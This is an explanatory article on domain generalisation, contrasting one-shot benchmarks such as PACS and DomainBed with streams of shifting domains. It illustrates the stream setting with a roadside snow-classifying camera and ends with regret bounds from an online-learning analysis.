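# Domain generalisation as a one-shot problem and as a stream of shifting domains

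## In what sense is standard domain generalisation a one-shot problem?

Domain generalisation is an area of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from a source absent from their training. A data source, called a domain, might be a hospital, a camera, a country or a style of drawing. In the standard, one-shot setting, researchers train a model on labelled data from several source domains, freeze it, and score it once on a held-out target domain. Many deployed systems instead work in a stream setting, where one domain follows another for months or years and the operators measure errors and retrain as they go. The two settings share most of their vocabulary and many of their methods, but they give a learner very different evidence.

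### A benchmark of four picture styles

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the image benchmark PACS, named after its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Every image shows a dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house or person. Of the 9,991 images, *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 as photos, 2,048 as paintings, 2,344 as cartoons and 3,929 as sketches. Earlier benchmarks had consisted of photos from different cameras or collections, and Li and colleagues objected that anyone short of photos can gather more. Sketches and paintings in a given style are scarcer, so a recogniser for them needs to draw on data from other domains.

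To use PACS, a researcher trains on three styles, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each style has been the target once. The headline score is the average of the four accuracies. This procedure, called leave-one-domain-out testing, is standard in the field. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it and reported accuracies of 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The network had already learned from ordinary photographs before it was trained on PACS, which raises doubt about how "unseen" the photo domain was. Web-scale pretraining makes that doubt much larger.

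Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of an input X (here an image) and a label Y (here one of the seven categories). The method behind the four scores is the plainest one available, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the n labelled examples from all the source domains and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

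where ℓ measures the error on a single example. ERM makes no use of the information about which domain an example came from.

A target can differ from the sources in several ways, often at once. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce grainier images, but the same tissue still gets the same diagnosis. Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, as when influenza accounts for more of a clinic's patients in January than in July. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, a reading that was once normal now counts as hypertension. PACS is mainly a case of covariate shift, since a giraffe has the same label in a sketch as in a photo.

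### Domains as draws from a distribution

The usual explanation of why three styles should be informative about a fourth goes back to 2011, when *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, gave the problem its first formal statement. Their example was flow cytometry, which measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. A pathologist looking for leukaemia first marks by hand which cells are lymphocytes. The measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is treated as a domain, and only the past patients' data are labelled.

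The model has two stages. It starts from a distribution μ whose draws are themselves distributions. The source domains P₁, …, P_N are N independent draws from μ, and the labelled examples in each domain are independent draws from that domain's Pᵢ. The target P_T is one more independent draw from μ. A good predictor is one with a low expected loss over both stages:

R(f) = E_{P_T ∼ μ} E_{(X,Y) ∼ P_T} [ ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

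If domains are independent draws from the same distribution, they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same N domains is equally probable. A learner could therefore shuffle its source domains before training without lowering its expected accuracy, and the last domain is no better a guide to the target than the first. This idealisation is sensible when the domains are patients or drawing styles, but when they are years it discards the trend, and leave-one-domain-out testing would include training on 2025 data to predict 2022. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the idealisation the i.i.d.-domains assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") and suggests that future work relax it by using knowledge of how domains depend on one another.

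The two-stage model also changes what counts as sample size. In a longer treatment, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, bound the gap between a predictor's average loss on the source data and its expected loss on a new domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than a term for the richness of the class of predictors plus

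B √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ),

where B is the largest possible loss and N is the number of domains. The number of examples per domain does not appear in it. With the three source domains of a PACS run and 95% confidence, this term alone comes to 0.71 B, which is close to no guarantee at all; bringing it down to 0.05 B takes about 600 domains. The 2011 bound does contain a term that shrinks as examples accumulate within each domain, but it sits beside terms in 1/√N that stay the same however many examples there are. Another ten thousand sketches would do little for them. Another ten styles would help.

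These are upper bounds, and models trained on three styles do far better in practice than 0.71 suggests. But the dependence on the number of domains does not come from one proof alone. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains a learner needs to keep its error below a chosen threshold on nearly every domain in a family. For a min-max variant of ERM, which minimises the error on the worst source domain, the share of new domains on which the error exceeds the threshold falls roughly as d/N. The domain shattering dimension, d, is the largest number of domains on which the available predictors can produce every possible pattern of clear success and clear failure. They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so a better algorithm cannot in general make up for a shortage of domains. *Rural Readiness* (2026) has since tightened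 the upper bound.

### One round and no feedback

Standard domain generalisation is one-shot because it has a single round. The model is trained once and then stays fixed, so it never learns from its errors on the target domain. A PACS experiment has four rotations, but each starts from the same initial network, so mistakes on sketches in one rotation do not affect the model tested on cartoons in another.

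The "one" in "one-shot setting" refers to the number of rounds. The term is unrelated to one-shot learning, which is the task of recognising a new category from a single labelled example. A PACS model trains on several thousand images and has no new categories to recognise. Li and colleagues call domain generalisation a "zero-shot problem" because no further learning takes place on the target, so their "zero" refers to the number of target examples used for learning.

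Domain adaptation is the problem most closely related to domain generalisation. In its common unsupervised form, developers have unlabelled data from the target domain during training, such as images from the new hospital without the diagnoses, so they can fit the model specifically to that hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare such problems by the data available in each, as do Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) in *HAROOD*, a benchmark for recognising human activities from body-worn sensors. The table draws on both comparisons.

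| Setting | Data for training | What happens on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source domains | A frozen model makes predictions |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source domains and unlabelled target data | A model already fitted to the target makes predictions |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled source domains | The model updates from unlabelled inputs during use |
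| Continual learning | An open-ended sequence of labelled domains | Training continues, and tests cover the whole sequence |

The line between the first two rows was less sharp in 2011. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's predictor took two inputs, the cell to classify and the entire unlabelled sample from the new patient, as a pathologist looks at the whole plot before labelling any part of it. The predictor did not change after training, but its output depended on the target's inputs. After training on ten patients, it misclassified 2.29% of cells in 25 others, against 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data, so the extra input helped very little there. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, observe that most later work dropped the extra input and looks for a single function of X. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the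 original idea, together with test-time adaptation, between domain generalisation and domain adaptation.

### What the methods assume

Without target data, every method has to assume that something stays the same across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable, and the families of methods differ mainly in which assumption they make. Most methods treat a network as a featuriser φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a label.

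Feature alignment methods aim for features whose distribution is the same in every source domain. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) is an early example. CORAL, a later, simpler method, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. Domain-adversarial networks (DANN) include a second network trained to identify the domain from the features, while φ is trained to produce features that make this network fail. Label shift causes problems for these methods. If one hospital has twice the share of sick patients of another, their feature distributions should differ, and forcing them to match can make sick and healthy patients harder to distinguish. The variant C-DANN therefore aligns features separately within each label.

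Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires the same linear classifier w, applied to the features φ, to be optimal in each source domain. Suppose cows stand on grass in 90% of the pictures from one farm and 60% of those from another. A classifier that relied on grass would need different weights for the two farms, while one that relied on the animal's shape would not, so the condition favours shape. IRM and feature alignment are the main forms of invariant learning.

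GroupDRO keeps the ERM objective but gives more weight to source domains with larger errors. Data augmentation changes the images with random crops, colour distortion or conversion to greyscale, so that features that vary under these changes stop being useful. Inter-domain Mixup trains on blends of examples from two domains. Meta-learning methods such as MLDG imitate the final test during training. At each step, they hold out some source domains and favour updates computed on the rest that also reduce the loss on the held-out domains.

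### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, each tested with its own networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, whose first release covered nine algorithms, including ERM, and seven image datasets. For each algorithm and each held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices a developer makes before training, such as the learning rate. They ran the entire study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

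Much of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper concerns how to choose among the 20 resulting models, which is difficult in the one-shot setting because there is no target data to compare them on. They examine three selection rules. Training-domain validation holds out a fifth of each source domain and chooses the model that is most accurate on the pooled held-out data. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation withholds each source domain in turn, chooses the settings with the best average accuracy on the withheld domains, and retrains on all the source domains. The oracle rule chooses using labelled target data, which breaks the terms of the problem, so they report it only as a reference point. They recommend that the field regard any method without a selection rule as incomplete.

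With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets, and CORAL, the best of its eight rivals, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. On PACS, ERM scored 85.7%, above the 84.5% of the best earlier published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared. They attributed ERM's performance to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledged that some rivals might overtake it with similar improvements.

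The selection rule could matter more than the method. Colored MNIST is a synthetic dataset of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label varies by domain. IRM is meant to discard false cues of this kind. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on the dataset and ERM scored 58.5%. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. The candidates included good IRM models, but accuracy on the source domains did not show which ones they were.

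Zhu and colleagues suggest that ERM has a strong record because, on the usual image benchmarks, one function of the input is optimal in every domain. Information about the domain therefore doesn't help, and pooling the data does no harm. This no longer holds under concept drift, which they call posterior drift. If two groups of annotators disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, a pooled classifier has to give both groups the same answer. Zhu and colleagues compare the best pooled classifier with the best one that also receives some description of the domain. The pooled classifier's extra error is at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree, and at least that disagreement weighted by how decisively the evidence favours the informed classifier's answer. On this account, ERM succeeds partly because the benchmarks contain little concept drift.

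### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons mostly confirm that changing the training objective alone is an unreliable way to beat ERM. In the largest, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from phone sensors. None of twelve alternative objectives significantly outperformed ERM on average over four network designs, and several did significantly worse when the target was a new dataset. Combining changes to training and architecture worked better. The best configuration for new datasets beat plain ERM by 2.9 points, and the best for new phone positions on the body beat it by 4.9. Both used ERM++, a more carefully trained version of ERM, with an architecture that adjusts its filters to each input, and the second added self-supervised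 pretraining. Lu and colleagues tested 16 methods on six sensor datasets and also found no consistent winner, though they suggest CORAL and two gradient-matching methods, Fish and Fishr, to anyone unsure what to choose.

The evidence is more mixed for models that combine video, sound and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on 95 cross-domain tasks and describe the gains of specialised methods over ERM as marginal. Some of their results are hard to reconcile with that description. In diagnosing motor faults, the MOOSA method averaged 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, and on kitchen videos with sound, the MBCD method led ERM by five points. In sentiment analysis, however, the best method's lead was under one point. Their data more firmly support the conclusion that rankings do not carry over from task to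 task, since MBCD did well on the kitchen videos but came last on motor faults.

PACS is still in use, but scores from different papers need to be compared with care. In the 2020 DomainBed results, ERM averaged 85.7%, IRM 84.4% and CORAL 86.0%. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints figures from the 2021 version of DomainBed, which are 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8%, 81.1% and 83.5% for the same three methods, and a top score of 87.3% for a method that also changes the network's architecture. ERM's score varies by about two points between these papers, which is as large as the gains reported for many new methods.

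How much a method can gain also depends on the pretrained network, or backbone, it builds on. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a lead of 2.1 points on PACS with the backbone frozen. With the whole network fine-tuned and photos held out, its method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds that on strong backbones competing methods often do no better than a simple classifier on the pretrained features, or do worse, although its own method keeps a clear lead. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), however, reports a gain on a strong backbone. It trains a model per source domain and merges them. With a large version of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, the merged model beat ERM's 74.3% by 4.7 points over five datasets. As with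 most such results, the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the method, and DomainBed's history is a reason to wait for an independent one.

Model selection has not become easier since 2020. Napoli and Borin saved each model at intervals during training and compared the version picked by source-domain validation with the version that performed best on the target. For their fullest combinations of changes, validation recovered 53% of the available gain on new datasets and 26% on new phone positions. They would have needed labelled target data to identify the better versions.

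## What changes when domains arrive one after another?

A one-shot benchmark fixes in advance which data have labels, whether the model may change and what the score covers. When domains arrive in sequence, research groups have to choose these settings themselves, and they have chosen differently. As a result, problems with similar names can have quite different requirements.

Suppose a classifier labels the latest image from a camera beside a mountain road "bare", "wet" or "snowy" every three minutes, and the road authority uses the labels to decide when to send out ploughs. Over a year the camera passes through four seasons and many spells of fog and storm, and in June a technician replaces its scratched lens with a sharper one. Fog and the new lens cause covariate shift, and the extra snow in winter causes label shift. Concept drift occurs if the authority decides that a thin dusting no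 longer counts as snowy.

Real cameras face much the same conditions. Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014), in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, used a classifier to detect whether any car was in or near an intersection in two weeks of images from a fixed traffic camera. Shadows, fog, snow and a nightly switch to infrared kept changing the images. Toikka, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025), in *Label Correction for Road Segmentation Using Road-side Cameras*, used 927 cameras across Finland over one winter, and note that wind, vibration and temperature can turn even a stationary camera over time. *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (2025) examined a network in which more than half the cameras kept a fixed view and the rest shifted occasionally or often.

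### How the domains change

If each month of images is one domain, the order of the months is informative because November resembles October but is darker and colder. Some stream problems omit this information by design. *DEJA VU* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents its domains in random order, as if someone moved the camera to a randomly chosen road each month.

Even a true time series is only partly predictable. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts temporal domain generalisation, which looks for a pattern in past drift and extrapolates it, with research on concept drift, which mostly treats change as unpredictable and reacts afterwards. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) takes the second view but allows that some changes can be known in advance. The camera needs both approaches. Winter comes on schedule, but the June lens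 change can't be predicted from the May images, though it might be from the maintenance calendar.

The pace of change also varies, and all the patterns that Gama and colleagues describe can occur with the roadside camera. Fitting the new lens is a sudden change. Grime building up on the old lens is an incremental change, because the image passes through many intermediate states. Their survey uses "gradual" more narrowly, for a change in which two conditions alternate before one takes over, as when the first snowy days of October fall among days with bare ground. Winter is a recurring change. A bird that blocks the lens for one image is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

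These categories are not firm. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers count incremental drift as a type of gradual drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as gradual if the change over a chosen period ν does not exceed a chosen limit μ. With the same μ, a three-hour snowfall could count as gradual drift if ν is one minute but not if ν is one day.

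A learner does not always know where one domain ends and the next begins. If the technician logs the lens replacement, the authority can start a new model that afternoon; otherwise the model has to infer the change from the images. Fixed time windows are a poor substitute for known boundaries. Hoffman and colleagues object that a single window can combine sunshine, a snowstorm and night-time images, which then all receive the same correction.

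Conditions tend to change more regularly in benchmarks than on real roads. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test sequence for models that adapt during use. On one common dataset, 15 kinds of artificial image damage follow one another in a fixed order, each lasting exactly 10,000 images, with abrupt changes between them. The model doesn't know when these changes occur. Newer protocols blend neighbouring domains, vary their length or bring old ones back. Others make consecutive inputs resemble one another, as when every image in a batch from a snowy afternoon has the same label. *SHIFT* (2022), a synthetic driving dataset, has 4,250 sequences with fixed conditions and another 600 in which conditions such as rain or daylight vary continuously.

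### What the learner may see, change and keep

When true labels are available, a stream learner can follow a simple loop that Gama and colleagues call predict, diagnose and update. The classifier predicts an image's label, the true label arrives, and the learner measures the error and adjusts the model. The true label may come late. If a plough driver reports the state of the road two hours after the camera took the picture, the classifier will already have labelled 40 more images.

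Often no labels arrive after the initial set. Hoffman and colleagues gave their learner 50 labelled images, covering two and a half hours, and then tested it on unlabelled images for up to five days. The lack of new labels rules out ordinary online learning. It also makes a change in the meaning of a label impossible to detect, because if the authority redefines "snowy", the images look exactly as they did before.

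Labels can also be missing where they would help most. Toikka and colleagues marked the road by hand in one image per camera, then used automatic image alignment to copy the marking to the camera's other images. Alignment failed on about two thirds of the training images, which they discarded. Many of the discarded images were dark or showed extreme weather, so the remaining labels under-represented the conditions that a winter road classifier most needs to learn.

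Some settings allow no updating, some allow one round of retraining per domain, and others allow a small adjustment after every batch of images. The rules on storage matter just as much. An authority that keeps last winter's images can retrain on them in October. If privacy law makes it delete them, it can rely only on what the model has retained from winter. A learner may also be allowed to keep a small sample. *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, allows 200 stored items for all past domains together. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), access to source data anchors an adapting model, while adapting without it, online and with no resets, suits private or streaming data but raises the risk of drift.

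### Which domains count towards the score

*Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of datasets that change over the years, offers two ways to score a model. Eval-Fix picks one date, trains on the data before it and tests on the data after it. For the camera, that might mean training on everything up to December and testing on all of the next year. At every time step, Eval-Stream tests the model on the next K steps and then lets it update. With monthly data and K = 3, the January model is tested on February to April, and the February model on March to May. Eval-Stream is closer to what an organisation that retrains regularly would see.

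Liu and colleagues measure a model's accuracy on a new domain before it has trained on it, its accuracy on that domain straight afterwards, and its accuracy on earlier domains once training has moved on. They focus mainly on what they call the "Unfamiliar Period", the time before and during adaptation to a new domain. For the ploughs, this is the first snowy morning of the year, and a test run only after the model has adapted to winter would miss it.

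An evaluation should count performance on past domains only if those domains will return. A classifier that forgets summer images during the winter will fail in June, but forgetting images from a scratched lens does no harm once the lens has been discarded. Averaging performance over all past domains penalises both kinds of forgetting equally.

### Six named settings

Most named stream problems are particular combinations of these choices.

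| Setting | Labels | Order and boundaries | Updates and old data | Score covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal domain generalisation | On every source domain | Order informative; boundaries marked | Training on all source domains together; no target data | Future domains |
| Continual domain generalisation over temporal drift | On every source domain | Order informative; boundaries marked | One update per domain; earlier data unavailable | The next K domains |
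| Unsupervised continual domain shift learning | On the first domain only | Order may be random; boundaries marked | One update per domain; small store of old examples | Future, current and past domains |
| Domain-generalisable continual learning | On every task, each from a single domain | No assumed trend; boundaries marked in training | One update per task; earlier data unavailable | All classes so far, in all domains so far |
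| Continual test-time adaptation | None during use | No assumed trend; boundaries unmarked | An update on each batch; normally no source data | Current inputs, as they arrive |
| Online learning with labels | After each prediction, perhaps late | Change usually unpredictable; boundaries unmarked | Updates as labels arrive; old data kept or discarded | Current inputs, before their labels arrive |

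In the first setting, the authority has several years of labelled images on disk and wants a classifier for the coming winter. In the second, which comes from *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023), the same labelled images arrive one month at a time, and each month's images become unavailable before the next month's arrive. Xie and colleagues argue that storing everything and retraining from scratch takes too many resources where data accumulate quickly.

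In unsupervised continual domain shift learning, staff label only the images from the camera's first month. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) defines a stricter setting, continual test-time adaptation, in which the model arrives already trained and without its training data. It predicts a label for the current input, adjusts itself for future ones, and isn't told when the weather changes. In online learning with labels, as in the plough driver's loop, the model receives the correct label after it predicts and uses it to update itself.

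*Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a setting of the same name, in which new classes arrive as well as new domains. Suppose the classifier learns "snowy" from images taken through the old lens and later learns "flooded" from images taken through the new one. The test includes snow through the new lens and floods through the old one, neither of which appeared in the training data.

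### Temporal domain generalisation, formally

Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, give a definition under the name "evolving domain generalisation". The learner receives T source domains in time order, D₁, …, D_T. Domain D_t contains n_t labelled examples,

D_t = {(x_{t,i}, y_{t,i})}, i = 1, …, n_t.

The targets are the next M domains, D_{T+1}, …, D_{T+M}, and no data from them are available during training. Neighbouring domains may differ only by a limited amount:

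0 ≤ 𝔻(D_t, D_{t+1}) ≤ ε,

where 𝔻 is a measure of distance between distributions and ε is the largest step allowed. Both the inputs and their relation to the labels may drift.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem by their timestamps. The discrete version assumes equal gaps between domains, and the learner must produce a model for the next one. The continuous version allows uneven gaps, such as one caused by a six-week power cut at the camera, and the learner must produce a model for any chosen future time. It may therefore produce one set of parameters for 1 December and another for 1 February, using only the dates and past data.

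The bound on neighbouring domains limits how far future domains can move but not in which direction. If 𝔻 obeys the triangle inequality, domain T+m lies within mε of domain T, so the guarantee weakens with every step ahead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qin and colleagues give as an example of 𝔻, does not obey it, so the bounds on each step do not simply add up. To predict a direction, a learner needs a further assumption. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution changes over time "following certain patterns".

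### Trend and recency

A stream can supply two kinds of information that exchangeable domains lack, and they rest on different assumptions.

Suppose the camera's average image brightness is 100 in September, 90 in October and 80 in November. A learner that ignores order would prepare for the average, 90. A learner that relies on the most recent month would guess 80 for December. If brightness never changes by more than 10 a month, December must lie between 70 and 90, so that guess can be wrong by at most 10. A learner that follows the trend would guess 70, assuming that the decline will continue. By February, the monthly limit alone would allow anything from 50 to 110.

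The trend is the more valuable information when it holds and the more dangerous when it does not. A straight line through the autumn months predicts that February will be darker than December, though the days have been lengthening since the solstice. Yu and colleagues describe such cycles through the best model parameters at each time, θ\*(t), which nearly repeat after a period L:

θ\*(t) ≈ θ\*(t + kL), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

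A learner that has seen only one autumn cannot tell a cycle from a steady decline. Several years of data or a calendar would let it distinguish the two. Neither would help with the lens change, after which the most recent images are also a poor guide because they were taken through the old lens.

### One update affects every later prediction

Updating creates a second difference from the one-shot setting. A frozen classifier that mistakes fog for snow at nine o'clock is no more likely to do so at ten. An updating classifier can be. For continual test-time adaptation, Maharana and colleagues write the basic update as

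θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇ℒ(x_t; θ_t),

where θ_t stands for the model's parameters at step t, x_t for the current batch of inputs, α for the learning rate and ℒ for a loss computed without labels, often from the model's own predictions. Each step begins where the last one ended, so after 1,000 steps the parameters depend on all 1,000 batches and on their order.

If the classifier calls a foggy road snowy and then trains on its own answer, it strengthens the link between grey haze and snow. The next foggy image is then more likely to get the same wrong label, and the model trains on that too. Wang and colleagues call this error accumulation. A plough driver's report of "bare" would weaken the link, even if it arrived two hours late, which is why even a few labels matter so much in a stream. Good updates also last, so a model that adjusts correctly to the new lens in June benefits for the rest of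 the year.

For a model that keeps adapting, the result of a test therefore depends on its length, whereas a frozen model has the same expected accuracy on the thousandth pass through a set of images as on the first. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated a sequence of damaged images 100 times and found that one version of CoTTA, the adaptation method that Wang and colleagues proposed, outperformed a rival technique at first but fell below it after enough images.

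Informative order and lasting updates can occur separately. In temporal domain generalisation, the learner studies an informative sequence of domains but makes no updates once the targets begin. In Liu and colleagues' random sequences, the order carries no information about the next domain, but updates last, so two models that meet the same domains in different orders can end up with different parameters and errors. The roadside camera has both properties if its operators update it. The seasons make its past data useful for predicting later conditions, and updates made during a bad week of fog in November can still affect its labels in January.

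## What can be guaranteed over one round, and what over many?

A one-shot theorem bounds a single loss, while a theorem about a stream bounds the sum of losses over many rounds, including those caused by earlier bad updates. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) makes the two comparable by writing both as games in which a learner chooses a predictor and an adversary chooses the test domain.

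### The single-round game

Suppose the roadside classifier has one adjustable number, b, and two source domains. On bright images the best setting is b = 1 and the average loss is (b − 1)². On dark images the best setting is b = −1 and the average loss is (b + 1)². The learner picks b, the adversary sees it and picks the test domain, and the learner wants the lowest loss it can guarantee:

min_b max_{e ∈ 𝓔} R_e(b),

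where R_e(b) is the average loss on domain e and 𝓔 is the set of domains open to the adversary. At b = 0 the loss is 1 on both domains. Moving towards either one raises the loss on the other, so b = 0.2 already costs 1.44 on dark images. The minimax choice is therefore b = 0, with a guaranteed loss of at most 1.

Domain generalisation is about unseen domains, so the adversary should have more options than the two source domains. Mixtures of the source domains are a common addition, but they don't increase the worst-case loss. For example, a domain with 70% bright and 30% dark images has the average loss 0.7(b − 1)² + 0.3(b + 1)². An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so the adversary does at least as well by choosing the source domain with the higher loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for any finite set of source domains. The minimax problem over all mixtures, which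 GroupDRO addresses, therefore has the same solution as the problem over the source domains alone.

An earlier proposal for going beyond mixtures lets some weights be negative. The weights still sum to 1, but each may be as low as −α. With α = 0.5, the adversary can give bright images a weight of 1.5 and dark images a weight of −0.5, which produces

1.5(b − 1)² − 0.5(b + 1)² = (b − 2)² − 3.

The best setting is now b = 2, which is outside the range between the two source domains, so this is literally extrapolation. The adversary's best move is still always one of a short list of extreme combinations, one for each source domain. In this example, the learner's minimax choice is also still b = 0, and its worst loss is still 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that a single round fails to capture the intuition that extrapolation is harder than interpolation.

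### The repeated game

Their alternative runs for T rounds. In round t:

1. The learner chooses parameters β_t.
2. The adversary chooses weights λ_t for the source domains, and these define the round's test domain.
3. The learner incurs the loss f_t(β_t) = Σ_e λ_{t,e} R_e(β_t) and sees the whole function f_t before the next round.

Seeing f_t amounts to receiving unlimited labelled data from that round's domain. The results therefore do not account for errors from small samples, and they do not apply to streams without labels.

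The learner's score is its static regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single predictor in hindsight:

Reg_T = Σ_t f_t(β_t) − min_β Σ_t f_t(β).

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero, and the learner's average loss approaches (or beats) that of a predictor that could be identified only in hindsight. If the domains are independent draws from one distribution, as in the model of Blanchard, Lee and Scott, the learner's average loss approaches the lowest expected loss any fixed predictor can achieve.

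The one-shot problem is a special case in which the adversary plays each source domain once and then the target. A PACS run would have three training rounds, one for each source style, and a fourth for the held-out style.

The comparison with a fixed predictor affects which strategies are sensible. If only total loss counted, a worst-case adversary would make every round a repeat of the single-round game, and the learner would always choose b = 0. But real shifts are rarely adversarial, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a learner who keeps playing the minimax choice and keeps meeting the same domain should expect to meet it again, and should switch to the predictor that suits it.

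### Results for mixtures

The main results require every source domain's loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it is bowl-shaped and its curvature never falls below some positive number σ_min. This holds for a linear classifier trained on frozen features with a standard penalty on large weights, but not for a whole neural network.

When the adversary may play any mixture, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that optimal play by both sides leads to a regret of more than

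(g² σ_min / 16 σ_max²) log T,

where σ_max is the largest curvature and g measures how far the domains disagree. More exactly, the adversary can always find a mixture whose loss has a slope of at least g at the learner's parameters. In the bright-and-dark example both curvatures are 2 and g is 2, so the bound is one eighth of log T. The number of source domains does not appear in the formula. Ten domains that need nearly the same parameters can cost the learner less than two that need opposite ones.

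The proof splits each round t into two cases, according to how far the learner moves from the parameters that would have been best over all earlier rounds. If the learner moves well away, the adversary replays the average of those rounds, for which those parameters are still optimal. If the learner stays close, the adversary picks a domain whose loss is steep there, so a slightly different predictor does better in hindsight. In both cases the regret rises by at least a constant times 1/t, so after T rounds it is at least a constant times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T.

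ERM attains this rate. In the repeated game, ERM means choosing the parameters with the lowest total loss over all the rounds so far, which is known in online learning as follow-the-leader. Its regret is at most the sum of G²/(2tσ_min) over the rounds t, where G is the steepest slope encountered. If b stays between −1 and 1 in the example, this upper bound is about 21 after 100 rounds, while the lower bound is about 0.6. The bounds have very different constants, but both grow as log T.

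The learner knows all the source domains in advance, and the adversary can only mix them. Surprisingly, the best possible rate is still the same as against an adversary that can play any strongly convex loss.

A corollary applies the result to one-shot domain generalisation. After t domains, one further round adds regret on the order of 1/t, and ERM again achieves this. The fourth domain in a PACS run would add roughly 1/3, and the hundredth domain in a longer stream roughly 1/100, each times a constant that depends on how much the domains disagree. Rosenfeld and colleagues connect this to the DomainBed finding that no method reliably beats ERM. The connection is only suggestive, because the networks in DomainBed do not have convex losses.

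### Results for extrapolation

The learner can guarantee much less once the adversary can use negative weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on every set of strongly convex losses if the adversary sees the learner's parameters before choosing the weights.

The construction needs only two domains, with losses β² and β⁴ + β²/2. When α = 1, the adversary can weight one domain by 2 and the other by −1.

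- In rounds where the learner plays β between −1 and 1, the adversary chooses the combination 2β² − (β⁴ + β²/2) = 1.5β² − β⁴, which costs the learner at least 0.
- In all other rounds the adversary chooses β² alone, which costs the learner at least 1.

If at least half the rounds are of the second kind, the learner loses at least T/2, while β = 0 would have lost nothing. If more than half are of the first kind, β = 2 would have had a loss of −10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others, for a total below −3T. The regret is linear in T in both cases.

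Subtracting a strongly curved loss from a less curved one causes the trouble, because the result may not be convex. In the bright-and-dark example the two losses have equal curvature, so every combination stays strongly convex and ERM keeps its log T rate even under extrapolation. The proof also relies on a loss of −10, which would be impossible if the loss were a squared error. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a combination with negative weights may not be a probability distribution, and treat it as a reweighting of the losses.

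Sublinear regret is possible in principle against a weaker adversary that must fix its entire sequence before the first round. But achieving it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by encoding a network of linked points in the losses, so that the lowest achievable loss determines the size of the largest group with no two points linked. A fast learner with sublinear regret could estimate that size to within a factor of two, which is known to be NP-hard. The adversary in this proof plays the same loss in every round, so the learner's difficulty is entirely computational.

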